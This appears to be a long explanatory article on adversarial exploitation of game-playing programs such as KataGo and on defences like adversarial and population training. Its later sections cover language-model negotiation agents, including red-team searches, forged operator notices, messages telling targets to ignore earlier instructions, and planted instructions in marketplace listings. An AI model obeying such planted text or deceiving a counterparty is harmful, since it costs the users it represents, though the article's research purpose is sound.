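The adversary adapted by changing the ring and the group inside it. In the second round, it put a very large group inside. From the fourth to the sixth, it let the victim invade its territory and cut off a group there, which completed the ring. In the seventh and eighth, the inner group contained one or more *kos*, places where the players can take turns recapturing a single stone. The ninth adversary returned to a small, simple inner group.

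The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly when their victims used 16 visits or more. The ninth adversary later beat the same victims even at 4,096 visits, so the earlier results don't show that the defence had worked. The researchers think the three weaker adversaries had got stuck improving whichever attack they found first.

The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained against that victim at no more than 512 visits. It had also trained against every earlier victim in the series. A real attacker would probably see only the finished program, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries with no access to the intermediate victims.

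One adversary started from the early version of the original adversary. It leaves many of its stones in *atari*, where the victim could capture them on its next move. The victim builds a ring that includes several *bamboo joints*, pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. These joints are normally strong because if the opponent plays in the gap, the player can connect through the point beside it. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split one of the joints. The victim connects the joint, but this fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have saved it by capturing one of the stones in atari.

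This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other fresh adversary, which started from the finished ring-building version, passes on its first few moves before building a ring. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. When this adversary passes as Black, the victim could win immediately by passing too, because White gets extra points, but one of KataGo's settings prevents this. The researchers expect that without the setting they would have found another ring attack.

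At 512 visits, the fresh adversaries and the gift adversary searched slightly more positions than their victims, so they might have won by calculating better. This was not the main reason, because they still won 55% to 91% of games with 64 visits and 13% to 29% without any search.

At high visits, the final victim is thus well protected against the two attacks that started fresh, but the ninth adversary shows that it still has a weakness. It is unclear whether the fresh adversaries would have found that weakness with more training. Their progress had stalled, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a ring that worked against deep search.

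The defence also made the victim somewhat weaker at ordinary play. It remained far stronger than any human, but it lost 66% of its games against the undefended 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary, using 600 visits, won 59% of its games against the victim, which again used 4,096. The 2022 network won by playing Go well, while the adversary won by capturing a ring, so the win rates alone are not enough to tell which opponent had found a flaw.

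### Replacing the convolutional network

Every program known to be vulnerable to rings seemed to use a convolutional network, and Wu's theory of miscounted liberties relied on how such networks pass information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the vulnerability by training a program with a *vision transformer* instead. This network divides the board into two-by-two patches, and each patch can draw information from any other within a single layer.

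The transformer learned only from self-play games, with no seeded ring positions. It was less efficient than a convolutional network and needed 32,768 visits to play at the level of the best humans. A version using 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying a difficult opening that early versions of KataGo had also handled badly.

The original adversary had never played against a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting and found this attack easier to carry out than any other he tried.

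As a control, the team trained a small convolutional network in the same way. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary fine-tuned against the transformer, so the attack did not depend on a flaw specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. The transformer reached a higher level of play before becoming more vulnerable, which suggests that it may be slightly more robust.

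The adversary also beat the transformer regularly on a 13-by-13 board, which suggests that the transformer's weakness wasn't simply due to its 16 layers being too few to analyse a large ring. The researchers then built a position by hand on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average 80% chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White dropped to 2%. With 2,048 visits, it evaluated the original position correctly.

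The experiment rules out convolution as a necessary cause of the weakness. Self-play remains a likely cause, though the cause could also be a more general failing of deep learning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the transformer also learned by self-play. A version of Wu's theory could also still be right, since a transformer could learn some other shortcut for judging groups that fails when a group closes into a loop.

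Convolution may still make the problem worse. Tseng and colleagues cite another project, ResTNet, which combined convolutional and transformer layers and did better on a set of ring positions, though it still got some wrong. One commenter in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, had suspected convolution. The commenter conceded the point but noted that the attack on the transformer looks different from the original, and also suggested that the gift and atari attacks work by delaying the disaster until just beyond what the network can predict. That explanation is consistent with the two attacks failing against deeper search.

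### What the attacks cost

The table gives each adversary's total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of its victim's. All the adversaries used 600 visits.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary | Compute (% of victim's) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended 2022 network | 4,096 | Original ring | 10 | 97% |
| Undefended 2022 network | 10,000,000 | Original ring | 10 | 72% |
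| May 2023 network | 4,096 | Fine-tuned ring | 13 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | 512 | Gift | 6 | 91% |
| December 2023 network | 4,096 | Narrow ring | 13 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | 65,536 | Narrow ring | 13 | 27% |
| May 2024 network | 4,096 | Large ring | 9 | 75% |
| May 2024 network | 65,536 | Large ring | 9 | 56% |
| Final victim of nine rounds | 4,096 | Ninth adversary | 26 | 59% |
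| Final victim of nine rounds | 65,536 | Ninth adversary | 26 | 42% |
| Final victim of nine rounds | 512 | Fresh, atari | 5 | 81% |
| Final victim of nine rounds | 512 | Fresh, passing first | 9 | 91% |
| Vision transformer | 512 | Original ring | 393 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Fine-tuned ring | 467 | 78% |

The original adversary's training compute is given here as 10% of KataGo's, rather than the 14% that Wang and colleagues reported, because Tseng and colleagues made a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The percentages for the transformer are large because it was trained for only about 563 GPU-days. The fine-tuning alone took 73% as much compute as training the transformer.

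The results can be read favourably, as showing that the defences made KataGo harder to exploit. Each defence that used adversarial training stopped the original adversary. The attackers' total training rose from 2,223 GPU-days for the original adversary to 3,671 for the large-ring adversary. Even so, the large-ring adversary won less often at 4,096 visits than the original had against the undefended network. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more adversarial training would make KataGo too expensive to exploit.

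On the unfavourable reading, the compute an attacker needs has barely kept pace with the defender's. Beating the May 2024 network took about the same share of the victim's compute as beating the undefended one. An attacker who already had the 2023 adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. None of the victims was human-robust either, since each lost through a blunder that an amateur could have avoided.

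How much a defence protects the victim depends on how much the victim searches and on what the attacker starts with. Nine rounds of training worked well against the two fresh attackers at 4,096 visits, but badly at 512. The training did not work well at either setting against an attacker that had followed every round.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 GPU-days spent training the victims. This suggests that learning to beat a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. They propose looking for faster ways to produce varied attacks and for training methods that generalise better from each one. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play, for example with methods that train a population of different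 agents.

The experiment can't show how many more rounds would be enough. The compute used in each attack stage fluctuated between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days without rising steadily. The team also changed its rules for when to stop training, so these figures don't reliably measure how hard each victim was to beat.

### KataGo's newer networks

Tseng and colleagues did not attack any network released after May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that month, and testing it would have required substantial changes to their software.

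KataGo has changed considerably since then. In April 2026, its training site announced that a new, very strong large network would begin generating self-play games. In July 2026, the site announced the first official release to support transformers, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. It said the main training run would also switch to transformers once enough contributors had upgraded.

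A stronger network is not necessarily more robust. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which lists optional networks, warns that one optimised for matches against superhuman opponents might be fragile when behind or in unfamiliar situations. The earlier transformer experiment gives little reason to expect that changing the architecture alone will remove the ring weakness. But that transformer was not trained on ring positions, so a newer one that was would combine two defences that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a new adversary against the 2025 or 2026 networks, and without such a test their resistance to an adaptive attack remains unknown.

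## Experiments with training methods designed to reduce exploitability

Adversarial training in Go prepared KataGo for known attacks. Another approach is to change the game an agent plays during training so that it must also withstand opponents nobody has thought of. Some of these methods aim directly for a Nash equilibrium, some keep a large pool of opponents, and some let the attacker find its best reply before each update to the victim. The theory behind them is solid for small games, but evidence from large games is harder to interpret because a program can beat strong human players, as KataGo does, and still lose to an adversary.

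### Minimising regret in poker

Poker provides the clearest success, since researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in some versions of it. *Counterfactual regret minimisation*, which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, minimises regret separately at every decision point. The program plays against itself, and at each decision it works out how much more each action would have earned than its current policy. It weights that difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to this decision, and adds the result to a running total $R(a)$ for the action. In the next round it takes each action with probability

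$$\pi(a) = \frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),0)},$$

or picks at random if no total is positive. The finished policy is the average over all rounds.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player plays rock against paper. Paper would have earned 1 more and scissors 2 more, so in the next round the player chooses paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. The choices may keep changing from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average approaches an equilibrium.

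A variant of this method produced Cepheus, the program that essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. Its developers calculated an exact best response, which earned less than one thousandth of a big blind per hand. Training an adversary against Cepheus would be pointless, because no policy can earn more than that on average.

The no-limit game is too large for this calculation. In 2017 Libratus, a program that also relied on regret minimisation, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. The professionals compared notes in the evenings to look for weaknesses, while Libratus computed improvements to its strategy overnight. This tested Libratus harder than an ordinary match would, but four people playing for 20 days search for weaknesses far less thoroughly than an optimised adversary. DeepStack, another program of that period, was tested against the local best response method, which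 had won more than three big blinds a hand from earlier programs. The method lost to DeepStack at every setting tested. This is better evidence of low exploitability than a match win, although the method had also lost to a program with a known weakness.

### DeepNash in Stratego

Regret minimisation is hard to scale to games with high-dimensional states, as Czempin and Gleave (2022) note in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. In Stratego, for example, keeping a table of regrets is infeasible because each player commands 40 pieces and hides their ranks from the opponent. DeepMind's program DeepNash, published in 2022, learned the game by self-play with a neural network and a modified reward.

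Training starts from a reference policy $\rho$. If player $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the opponent takes $a_j$, player $i$ receives

$$r_i' = r_i - \eta\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} + \eta\log\frac{\pi_j(a_j)}{\rho_j(a_j)},$$

where $r_i$ is the ordinary reward and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. A player pays for moving away from the reference and collects the same amount when the opponent does, so the game remains zero-sum. The adjustment damps the cycling that ordinary self-play can fall into, and the policies settle down. The settled policies then become the new reference, and the process repeats. In the idealised version, the successive references approach an equilibrium.

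On Gravon, an online Stratego platform, DeepNash won 84% of its 50 ranked games against expert players and placed among the top three. Those games measure its strength but give no useful upper bound on its exploitability, because none of its opponents had trained against a frozen copy of the program.

### Growing a population of best responses

*Policy-space response oracles*, a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds a pool of policies for each player. It plays every policy against every opposing one and records the average results in a table. It then finds an equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a policy from their pool. Next it trains a new policy for each player as a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, adds it to the pool, and repeats the process.

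In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the next policy added is paper, which beats it. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so scissors is added next. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no new policy beats that mix on average. Because the pool keeps its old members, training doesn't return to rock after scissors, as self-play against only the latest version would.

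If each best response is exact, the process can stop only at an equilibrium. A learned best response is approximate, so the process can also stop because the learner missed an exploit, as happened to some of the Go attackers.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar (2019) was trained in a *league* that included agents trained only to find weaknesses in others. The main agents trained against the whole league and played more games against opponents that beat them. *Main exploiters* trained only against the current main agents, while *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses across the whole league. The league periodically stored frozen copies of all these agents as future opponents. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, but its opponents on the public server did not know when they were facing it, so they had little chance to study its habits. The exploiters deliberately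 looked for weaknesses, but the agents they attacked went on to train against them, so their attacks can't also serve as a test of the finished program.

### A population tested with new adversaries

Czempin and Gleave ran that test on a simpler population method. They trained one *protagonist*, the agent they wanted to protect, against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between the opponents learning against a fixed protagonist and the protagonist learning against all the fixed opponents. Every agent trained for the same number of timesteps, so the total was $n+1$ times the protagonist's. Afterwards, the researchers froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it.

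One test game was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. The victims trained for 25 million timesteps and the adversaries for up to 50 million. Against victims trained by self-play, the average adversary needed fewer than 15 million timesteps to get ahead. It needed almost twice as long against victims trained with a population of 80 opponents, but this defense required 81 times as many training timesteps as self-play.

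The advantage also faded as the adversaries kept training. They eventually outperformed the population-trained victims on average, while their average result against self-play victims got worse after about 20 million timesteps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against self-play victims is less stable. Individual self-play victims varied widely, and some resisted attack without special training. The averages are noisy because there were five victims per method and three adversaries for each.

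The training method worked better in the other game, Simple Push. A defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work this out by watching. The original attack failed in this game until the researchers added a channel through which each player could send one of 50 meaningless symbols. A new adversary playing as the defender then scored almost twice as much as an ordinary defender, even though an ideal player would ignore the channel. Training the aggressor against two opponents removed most of this weakness. Adversaries then had to train for at least as many timesteps as the aggressor had before they could outperform the opponents it trained against. Larger populations of opponents brought no further gain.

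The researchers suggest that the number of opponents needed in training depends on how many distinct high-level strategies a game offers. If so, two opponents may be enough for Simple Push, while Laser Tag has too many variations for even 80 to cover. They argue that the cost is often tolerable because a developer can limit how many games an outsider plays against the system. That argument doesn't apply to a program like KataGo, which anyone can download.

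### PATROL

PATROL, which Guo and colleagues published in 2023, also keeps a population, but it concentrates on the worst opponent. The researchers explain the need for this with matching pennies, a game in which the victim wins 1 if both players show the same side of a coin and loses 1 otherwise. If the victim shows heads 80% of the time, the adversary's best response is to always show tails, and the victim loses an average of 0.6 a round. If the victim then retrains fully against that adversary, it learns to always show tails, and the next adversary beats it every round by showing heads. Repeated retraining can therefore go on forever without reaching the safe policy of showing each side half the time.

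The algorithm creates $K$ policies for each of the two players. For each policy, it finds the opposing policy against which that policy performs worst, and trains it against that opponent for a fixed number of PPO updates. After repeating this many times, the algorithm plays the two pools against each other and keeps the strongest policy on each side. The main experiments used $K=2$.

Guo and colleagues' theorem states that the resulting pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ satisfies

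$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)-\varepsilon \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)+\varepsilon$$

for all policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, where $V$ is player 1's expected total reward. Neither player could then gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. The theorem assumes a two-player zero-sum game with simultaneous moves, a value function that is smooth and differentiable, and a learning rate within certain bounds. The error $\varepsilon$ comes from estimating long-term reward with a neural network. It shrinks as the network trains on more games, and halving it takes about four times as many.

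The guarantee does not cover turn-based games such as Go and poker, or the neutral bystanders that Peng and colleagues used as attackers. It also ensures only the value of the game, which may be low. In You Shall Not Pass, one side of PATROL's own pair won 24% of its games against the other, so even a perfect guarantee would ensure that side a win rate of no more than 24%.

The proof appears to have a gap. It derives an inequality about two successive policies in training, then uses a similar one that compares the current policy with the equilibrium. The second inequality holds if the value function is concave in player 1's policy, meaning that the function never rises above its tangents. But the theorem is supposed to cover non-concave functions too, and for those the first inequality does not establish the second. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for PATROL than the theorem.

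In seven small games with known equilibria, PATROL learned the equilibrium policy for both players every time. None of the competing methods converged on more than five of these 14 policies. Guo and colleagues then trained new adversaries against frozen victims in six larger games, including StarCraft II and the four robot contests. They used both Gleave and colleagues' attack and the later attack that provokes large changes in the victim's actions. On average, the adversaries won less often against PATROL's policies than those policies' own training opponents did. Against ordinary self-play victims, the adversaries from Gleave and colleagues' attack did better than those victims' training opponents. The methods were hard to tell apart in Sumo Ants, where adversaries rarely succeed.

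Training with PATROL did not reduce ordinary skill. In Kick and Defend, one of the agents released with the original games won 52% of its games against an opponent trained by self-play and 12% against one trained with PATROL. This advantage may come partly from extra computation, since PATROL trains several policies per player and all the methods ran for the same number of iterations. The adversaries were new, but they came from known attack algorithms.

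### Letting the attacker respond first

A victim can be robust even if the policy attacking it is not. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) therefore look only for the victim policy that performs best against its worst-case attacker, which is easier than making both sides unexploitable. In their leader-follower method, the attacker trains until it has a best response to the current victim, and the victim then takes one small step to improve against that attacker.

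Small steps avoid the cycle in matching pennies. A victim that shows heads 80% of the time loses 0.6 a round on average to an opponent playing the best response. Moving to 75% lowers its worst-case loss to 0.5, and further small steps bring it close to 50%, where it is safe. It may then step back and forth across 50%, but its loss stays small if the steps are small enough.

Training a complete best response before each step takes a lot of compute. In a version that takes less, both sides update together, but the attacker learns much faster so that it stays close to a best response. The researchers call this *timescale separation*.

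They also allow for an attacker with only partial control of the victim's opponent, such as someone who has hijacked a drone that sometimes still follows its normal program. At each timestep, the opponent follows the attacker's policy $\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\beta$ and its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ otherwise. The victim's score for robustness is

$$E(\pi_\nu) = -\min_{\pi_\alpha} V_\nu\big(\pi_\nu,\ (1-\beta)\hat\pi_\alpha+\beta\pi_\alpha\big),$$

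where $V_\nu$ is the victim's expected total reward, so a lower $E$ is better. The usual adversary corresponds to $\beta=1$.

For the version with complete best responses, the theorem says that the average of $E$ over the victims produced in training comes within $\delta$ of the lowest achievable value after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta^2}\,\mathrm{poly}\!\left(C,\ |S|,\ |A_\alpha|,\ |A_\nu|,\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

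rounds. Here $\mathrm{poly}$ stands for some polynomial, $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A_\alpha|$ and $|A_\nu|$ are the numbers of actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The coefficient $C$ is large if important states are rare at the start of a game. The result holds even though the problem is neither convex nor concave, which is a real advance over defences with only experimental support.

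Its main assumption is that each policy is a table with a separate, freely adjustable probability for every action in every state, which a neural network does not have. The number of rounds also grows with the number of states, which makes the bound useless for a game like Go. In the version that needs less computation, halving $\delta$ requires cutting the victim's step size by a factor of 256 and the attacker's by 16. Like the regret proof for self-play, the bound applies to a victim drawn at random from the whole training run, not to the final victim.

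Liu and colleagues also prove that an attacker with partial control can change the victim's total reward by at most $2\beta/(1-\gamma)^2$, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total reward cannot exceed 100, but the bound exceeds 100 once $\beta$ is above 0.5%. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for an attacker with a realistic degree of control.

The researchers tested the training method in Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which a computer can search the whole game tree for the best attack. The version with complete best responses reached the lowest exploitability, and the version that needed less computation came close when the attacker learned fast enough. In simulated sumo, they froze the trained victims and trained new attackers against them with PPO. These attackers did worse against victims trained with timescale separation than against those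 trained by self-play, fictitious play or adversarial training at a single speed. This held for full control and two levels of partial control. The theorem doesn't cover the sumo setting, where the victims were neural networks, but the result there supports the idea behind it.

### When sabotage pays

All these defences assume that whatever hurts the victim helps the adversary. In cooperative games, and in many bargaining situations, an adversary that only minimises the victim's reward can make both players do badly. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this *self-sabotage* and illustrates it with a small game. The victim chooses A or B, and its partner chooses C, D or E. Both earn 1 if they choose A and C or B and D, and nothing if they choose A and D or B and C. If the partner chooses E, both lose 1 whatever the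 victim does.

Plain adversarial training leads the partner to choose E every time. The victim learns nothing, because no other policy would do better against E. Training stalls even if the victim has a real weakness, such as always choosing A.

To solve this, the researchers restrict the adversary to policies that are a best response to *some* partner, though not necessarily to the victim. This rules out E, which is never the best choice. D is still allowed because it is the best reply to a partner who chooses B. An adversary that chooses D exposes the victim's habit of always choosing A, and the victim can fix this by choosing A and B equally often. It then averages 0.5 against either sensible partner. In a zero-sum game the restriction changes nothing, since the most damaging policy is already a best response to the victim.

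To enforce the restriction, the *rational policy gradient* algorithm pairs the adversary with a training partner called a *manipulator*. The adversary learns to maximize its own reward when playing with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to make the adversary harmful to the victim, but can influence the adversary only through how it plays. In each round, the algorithm simulates one or more of the adversary's next learning steps and plays the updated adversary against the victim. It then adjusts the manipulator so that those steps would leave the victim worse off, and the adversary takes a real learning step. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

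They used the method to attack an agent for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the new adversary. It had learned to expect both cooks to move around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved anticlockwise. Moving anticlockwise is a reasonable convention that doesn't fit the agent's, whereas a plain adversary sabotages the game.

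Lauffer and colleagues also compared defences in a game where two players collect red or green coins and earn 1 if they meet with matching colours. Neither player can see the other's position. The plain attack reduced every victim's reward to zero by refusing to collect coins, so it could not show which victim was more robust. Two attacks with the restriction were more informative. One minimises the victim's reward, and the other maximises *regret*, which here is the gap between what a second, specially trained agent earns with the adversary and what the victim earns. The table gives the average reward of four victims.

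| How the victim trained | Attack on reward | Attack on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| In a population of two diverse agents | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against an adversary that minimises its reward | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against an adversary that maximises its regret | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last three methods all used the restriction. The attack on regret shows that self-play is the least safe of the four methods, though it would look like one of the two safest if judged only by the attack on reward. A defence can therefore look good just because the attack used to test it is weak, even if the adversary is newly trained.

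In the population experiments, training with manipulators took about three times as long as training with the same algorithm without them, and about six times as long as ordinary training. The researchers also needed large batches of games to get stable estimates, and they have not proved that the adversary ends up satisfying the restriction.

The restriction also leaves out attackers who would accept a loss to hurt the victim, such as a firm trying to drive a rival out of business. It doesn't make an adversary fair, either. In the game of chicken, where both players suffer badly if neither gives way, the researchers' adversary never gives way and the victim learns to yield. Similarly, when two players divide 10 units, insisting on 9 counts as rational under this definition because it is a best response to someone who will accept 1.

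## Bargaining and market experiments with language-model agents

An opponent can influence a language-model agent through messages as well as moves, whereas a Go adversary can influence KataGo only by placing stones. The opponent can lie about its costs, invent a deadline, misdescribe the rules or plant instructions that appear to come from the system running the agent. This last tactic, called *prompt injection*, can work because a language model receives its own instructions and its opponent's messages as one stream of text and has to infer which parts to obey.

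Researchers measure the harm from exploitation in *surplus*, what a party gains from a deal compared with walking away. A seller with costs of 40 has a surplus of 15 if it sells at 55 and −20 if it sells at 20. An agent that knows its costs and is free to refuse has made a mistake if its surplus is negative, however skilled its opponent was. A small positive surplus is harder to interpret, because it can result from either exploitation or tough but honest bargaining.

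Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) found in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* that language models could negotiate significantly better outcomes by using certain behavioural tactics. Later researchers automated the search for such tactics.

### Searching for profitable messages

In March 2026, Wang, Politi and colleagues introduced *profit-driven red teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The target is a model with a fixed *prompt*, the written instructions that describe its task. The attacker is another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in every experiment, and only its prompt changes. The method approximates a best response by searching for the attacker prompt that earns the highest average surplus against the target.

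The researchers adapted an existing method for finding *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that make a model break its safety rules. The search starts from a plain prompt that explains the game and tells the attacker to maximise its payoff. In each round, it generates three variants of every prompt in a small pool, plays several games with each variant and averages the attacker's surplus. The four variants with the highest averages form the next pool. After five rounds, the search returns the best prompt.

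The search keeps whichever messages earn the attacker more, whether they are polite offers or forged notices, and nobody labels any message as deceptive or malicious. The original jailbreak method needed another language model to judge each attempt, but here the attacker's profit is the score.

A full round tests 12 variants, so the whole search covers at most about 60 prompts. The Go adversaries needed far more training, but GPT-5.2 can negotiate and lie before the search begins.

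The researchers then played 20 new games with the chosen prompt and 20 with the original. New games are necessary because the highest score in a search is usually partly due to luck.

### Deals worse than no deal

In the ultimatum bargaining game, two agents divide 100 units, and each has a private cost of 30. They have ten turns to make and answer proposals. If they agree, each agent's surplus is its share minus 30, so the surpluses add up to 40. Otherwise, both get zero. The table gives the average surplus against six target models.

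| Target | Attacker, before the search | Attacker, after the search | Target, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before the search, the attacker's average surplus was close to the 20 it would get from an even split. After the search, the attacker took 95 of the 100 units every time against GPT-OSS-120B, for a surplus of 95 − 30 = 65. The target kept 5, for a surplus of 5 − 30 = −25, although it could have had a surplus of zero by refusing.

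The average for GPT-5.2 combines two very different outcomes. Its surplus and the attacker's add up to 26, or 65% of the 40 that a deal produces, which suggests that GPT-5.2 refused to deal in about 7 of the 20 games. In the other 13, it would have lost about 20 on average while the attacker gained about 60, a 90–10 split. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have resisted more often than the other targets, but when it gave in, it lost almost as much as the weakest of them. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for the attacker's average runs from about 25 to 53.

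The attacker's average surplus also rose against every target in three other games. In one, the attacker played a customer renting a graphics processor for a day, which was worth 80 to the customer and cost the seller 40. Its surplus against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 29.1 to 60.3, which implies a price of about 20, or half the seller's cost. Against GPT-5.2 it rose from 17.9 to 36.8, which implies a price of about 43. GPT-5.2 therefore still made a small profit on average, and this result by itself could reflect hard bargaining.

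In another game, two players could fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each. They committed money in secret and got it back if the total fell short. GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 and lost 30, while the attacker paid nothing and gained 70.

In the last game, a sealed-bid auction, the attacker gained more from the search against Kimi-K2 than against any other target, raising its own surplus from 4.5 to 27.4 out of a possible 30. Kimi-K2 had been among the hardest targets to exploit in ultimatum bargaining and the project game, so a model's robustness in one game is a poor predictor of its robustness in another.

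Each result after the search comes from one selected prompt, so it is only a lower bound. A longer search or a different attacking model might change the ranking of the targets.

### Forged notices and ordinary pressure

In many of the successful messages, the attacker impersonated whoever was running the game. One message proposed a 95–5 split and claimed that a display fault had swapped the shares, so the target would really receive the 95. Others announced a "default settlement" and warned that the target would be marked down for haggling. In the project game, an attacker claimed that the system reliably recorded only the first commitment, so the target should go first and cover nearly the whole cost.

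Other messages were closer to everyday bargaining. One bidder suggested that both sides keep their bids to around 15, but then bid 20 itself. Some messages were honest, such as a plain offer of an even split.

Wang, Politi and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied mainly on negotiating tactics such as urgency and plausible constraints, rather than on prompt injection, but their own examples cast doubt on this. They sorted the messages into 21 groups, and the examples from six of these tell the target to ignore earlier instructions or its previous strategy. Examples from several other groups are disguised as official directives. The paper doesn't give the share of games in each group, so it is unclear which tactics caused most of the harm.

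### Thirty thousand untargeted tactics

People who write attacks by hand tend to try tricks that would work on other people. Language models asked for manipulative tactics do much the same, producing familiar ones such as extreme opening offers. In May 2026, Huang, Payne and colleagues described a way to generate stranger tactics in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*. They had a model draw about 12 negotiating tactics from each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles, or roughly 30,000 in total.

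Many of the articles had nothing to do with trade. An article on activation functions, which are part of the arithmetic inside a neural network, led to a buyer that claims a "vanishing gradient" in its wallet software prevents it from paying more than $3. An article on Aboriginal Australians, which mentions that rising seas once cut off some populations, led to a buyer that tells the seller it is stranded on an island and the water is rising.

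The researchers tested the tactics in a game about trading coffee beans. The seller has ten beans, each worth $4 to it, and the buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean benefits both sides. A seller that hands over all ten beans for $30 loses $10, because it values them at $40. GPT-5 played the buyer and followed one of the tactics for up to five turns.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of games, GPT-5 in 0.5%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%. When GPT-5 played against itself 1,000 times without the tactics, neither side made a loss. If its true loss rate without the tactics had also been 0.5%, the chance of seeing no losses would have been $0.995^{1000}$, or less than 1%, so the tactics very probably caused GPT-5's losses. The researchers report this comparison only for GPT-5. A small model may also sell below cost to an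 ordinary buyer, so the tactics may not have caused all of Qwen3-4B's losses.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the tactics work because they are strange. In their view, training has taught models to recognise manipulation that works on people, but a model has no learned response to a drowning coffee merchant, so it politely goes along with the story. They observed that models resisted conventional pressure, but they give no loss rates for it. A better test would have buyers make the same low offers in plain language. Without that comparison, some of the losses could be due to the buyer's demands rather than the strange story.

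### Average and worst-case losses

A loss rate of 0.5% seems hard to reconcile with the large losses in the red-teaming experiments. The two experiments measured different things. Let $L(\tau_i)$ be the probability that tactic $\tau_i$ makes a particular seller take a loss. Huang and colleagues estimated its average over a pool of $N$ tactics, whereas an attacker is interested in its maximum:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\tau_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_i L(\tau_i).$$

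If one tactic in 200 always works and the rest never do, the average loss rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who has found the right tactic succeeds every time. The average is also 0.5% if every tactic works once in 200 attempts, but then the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them.

Replaying the successful tactics against the same seller would show which case is closer to the truth. If the researchers had played each of the 30,000 tactics once against GPT-5, a loss rate of 0.5% would leave only about 150 to replay. Profit-driven red teaming selects successful tactics in this way in every round. An agent can therefore have a low average loss rate against untargeted tactics and still be unsafe. The two experiments used different games and different versions of GPT-5, so their numbers would not have matched exactly in any case.

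### Planted text in a simulated marketplace

In a two-party negotiation, an agent's only alternative to a bad deal is usually no deal. In a market, an agent can go to another seller, which should offer some protection, but a dishonest seller can try to stop it from considering the others. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market, where assistant agents shop for customers and service agents answer for restaurants or contractors. An assistant searches the listings, exchanges messages, receives proposals and pays.

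The customer's utility from a purchase is

$$U = V F - P,$$

where $P$ is the price and $V$ is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any of them. Suppose the items cost $20 on average, so $V$ is $40. Paying $18 to a restaurant that meets all the requirements gives a utility of $22. Paying the same amount to one without the outdoor seating the customer asked for gives −$18.

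The researchers wrote manipulative text into some businesses' descriptions. Three versions copied fake awards, invented popularity and scare stories about competitors from tactics used on people. Two more contained planted instructions for the assistants. The milder one was an order to always choose that business. The stronger one was a fake emergency system message claiming that health officials had closed one competitor and that the FBI was investigating others.

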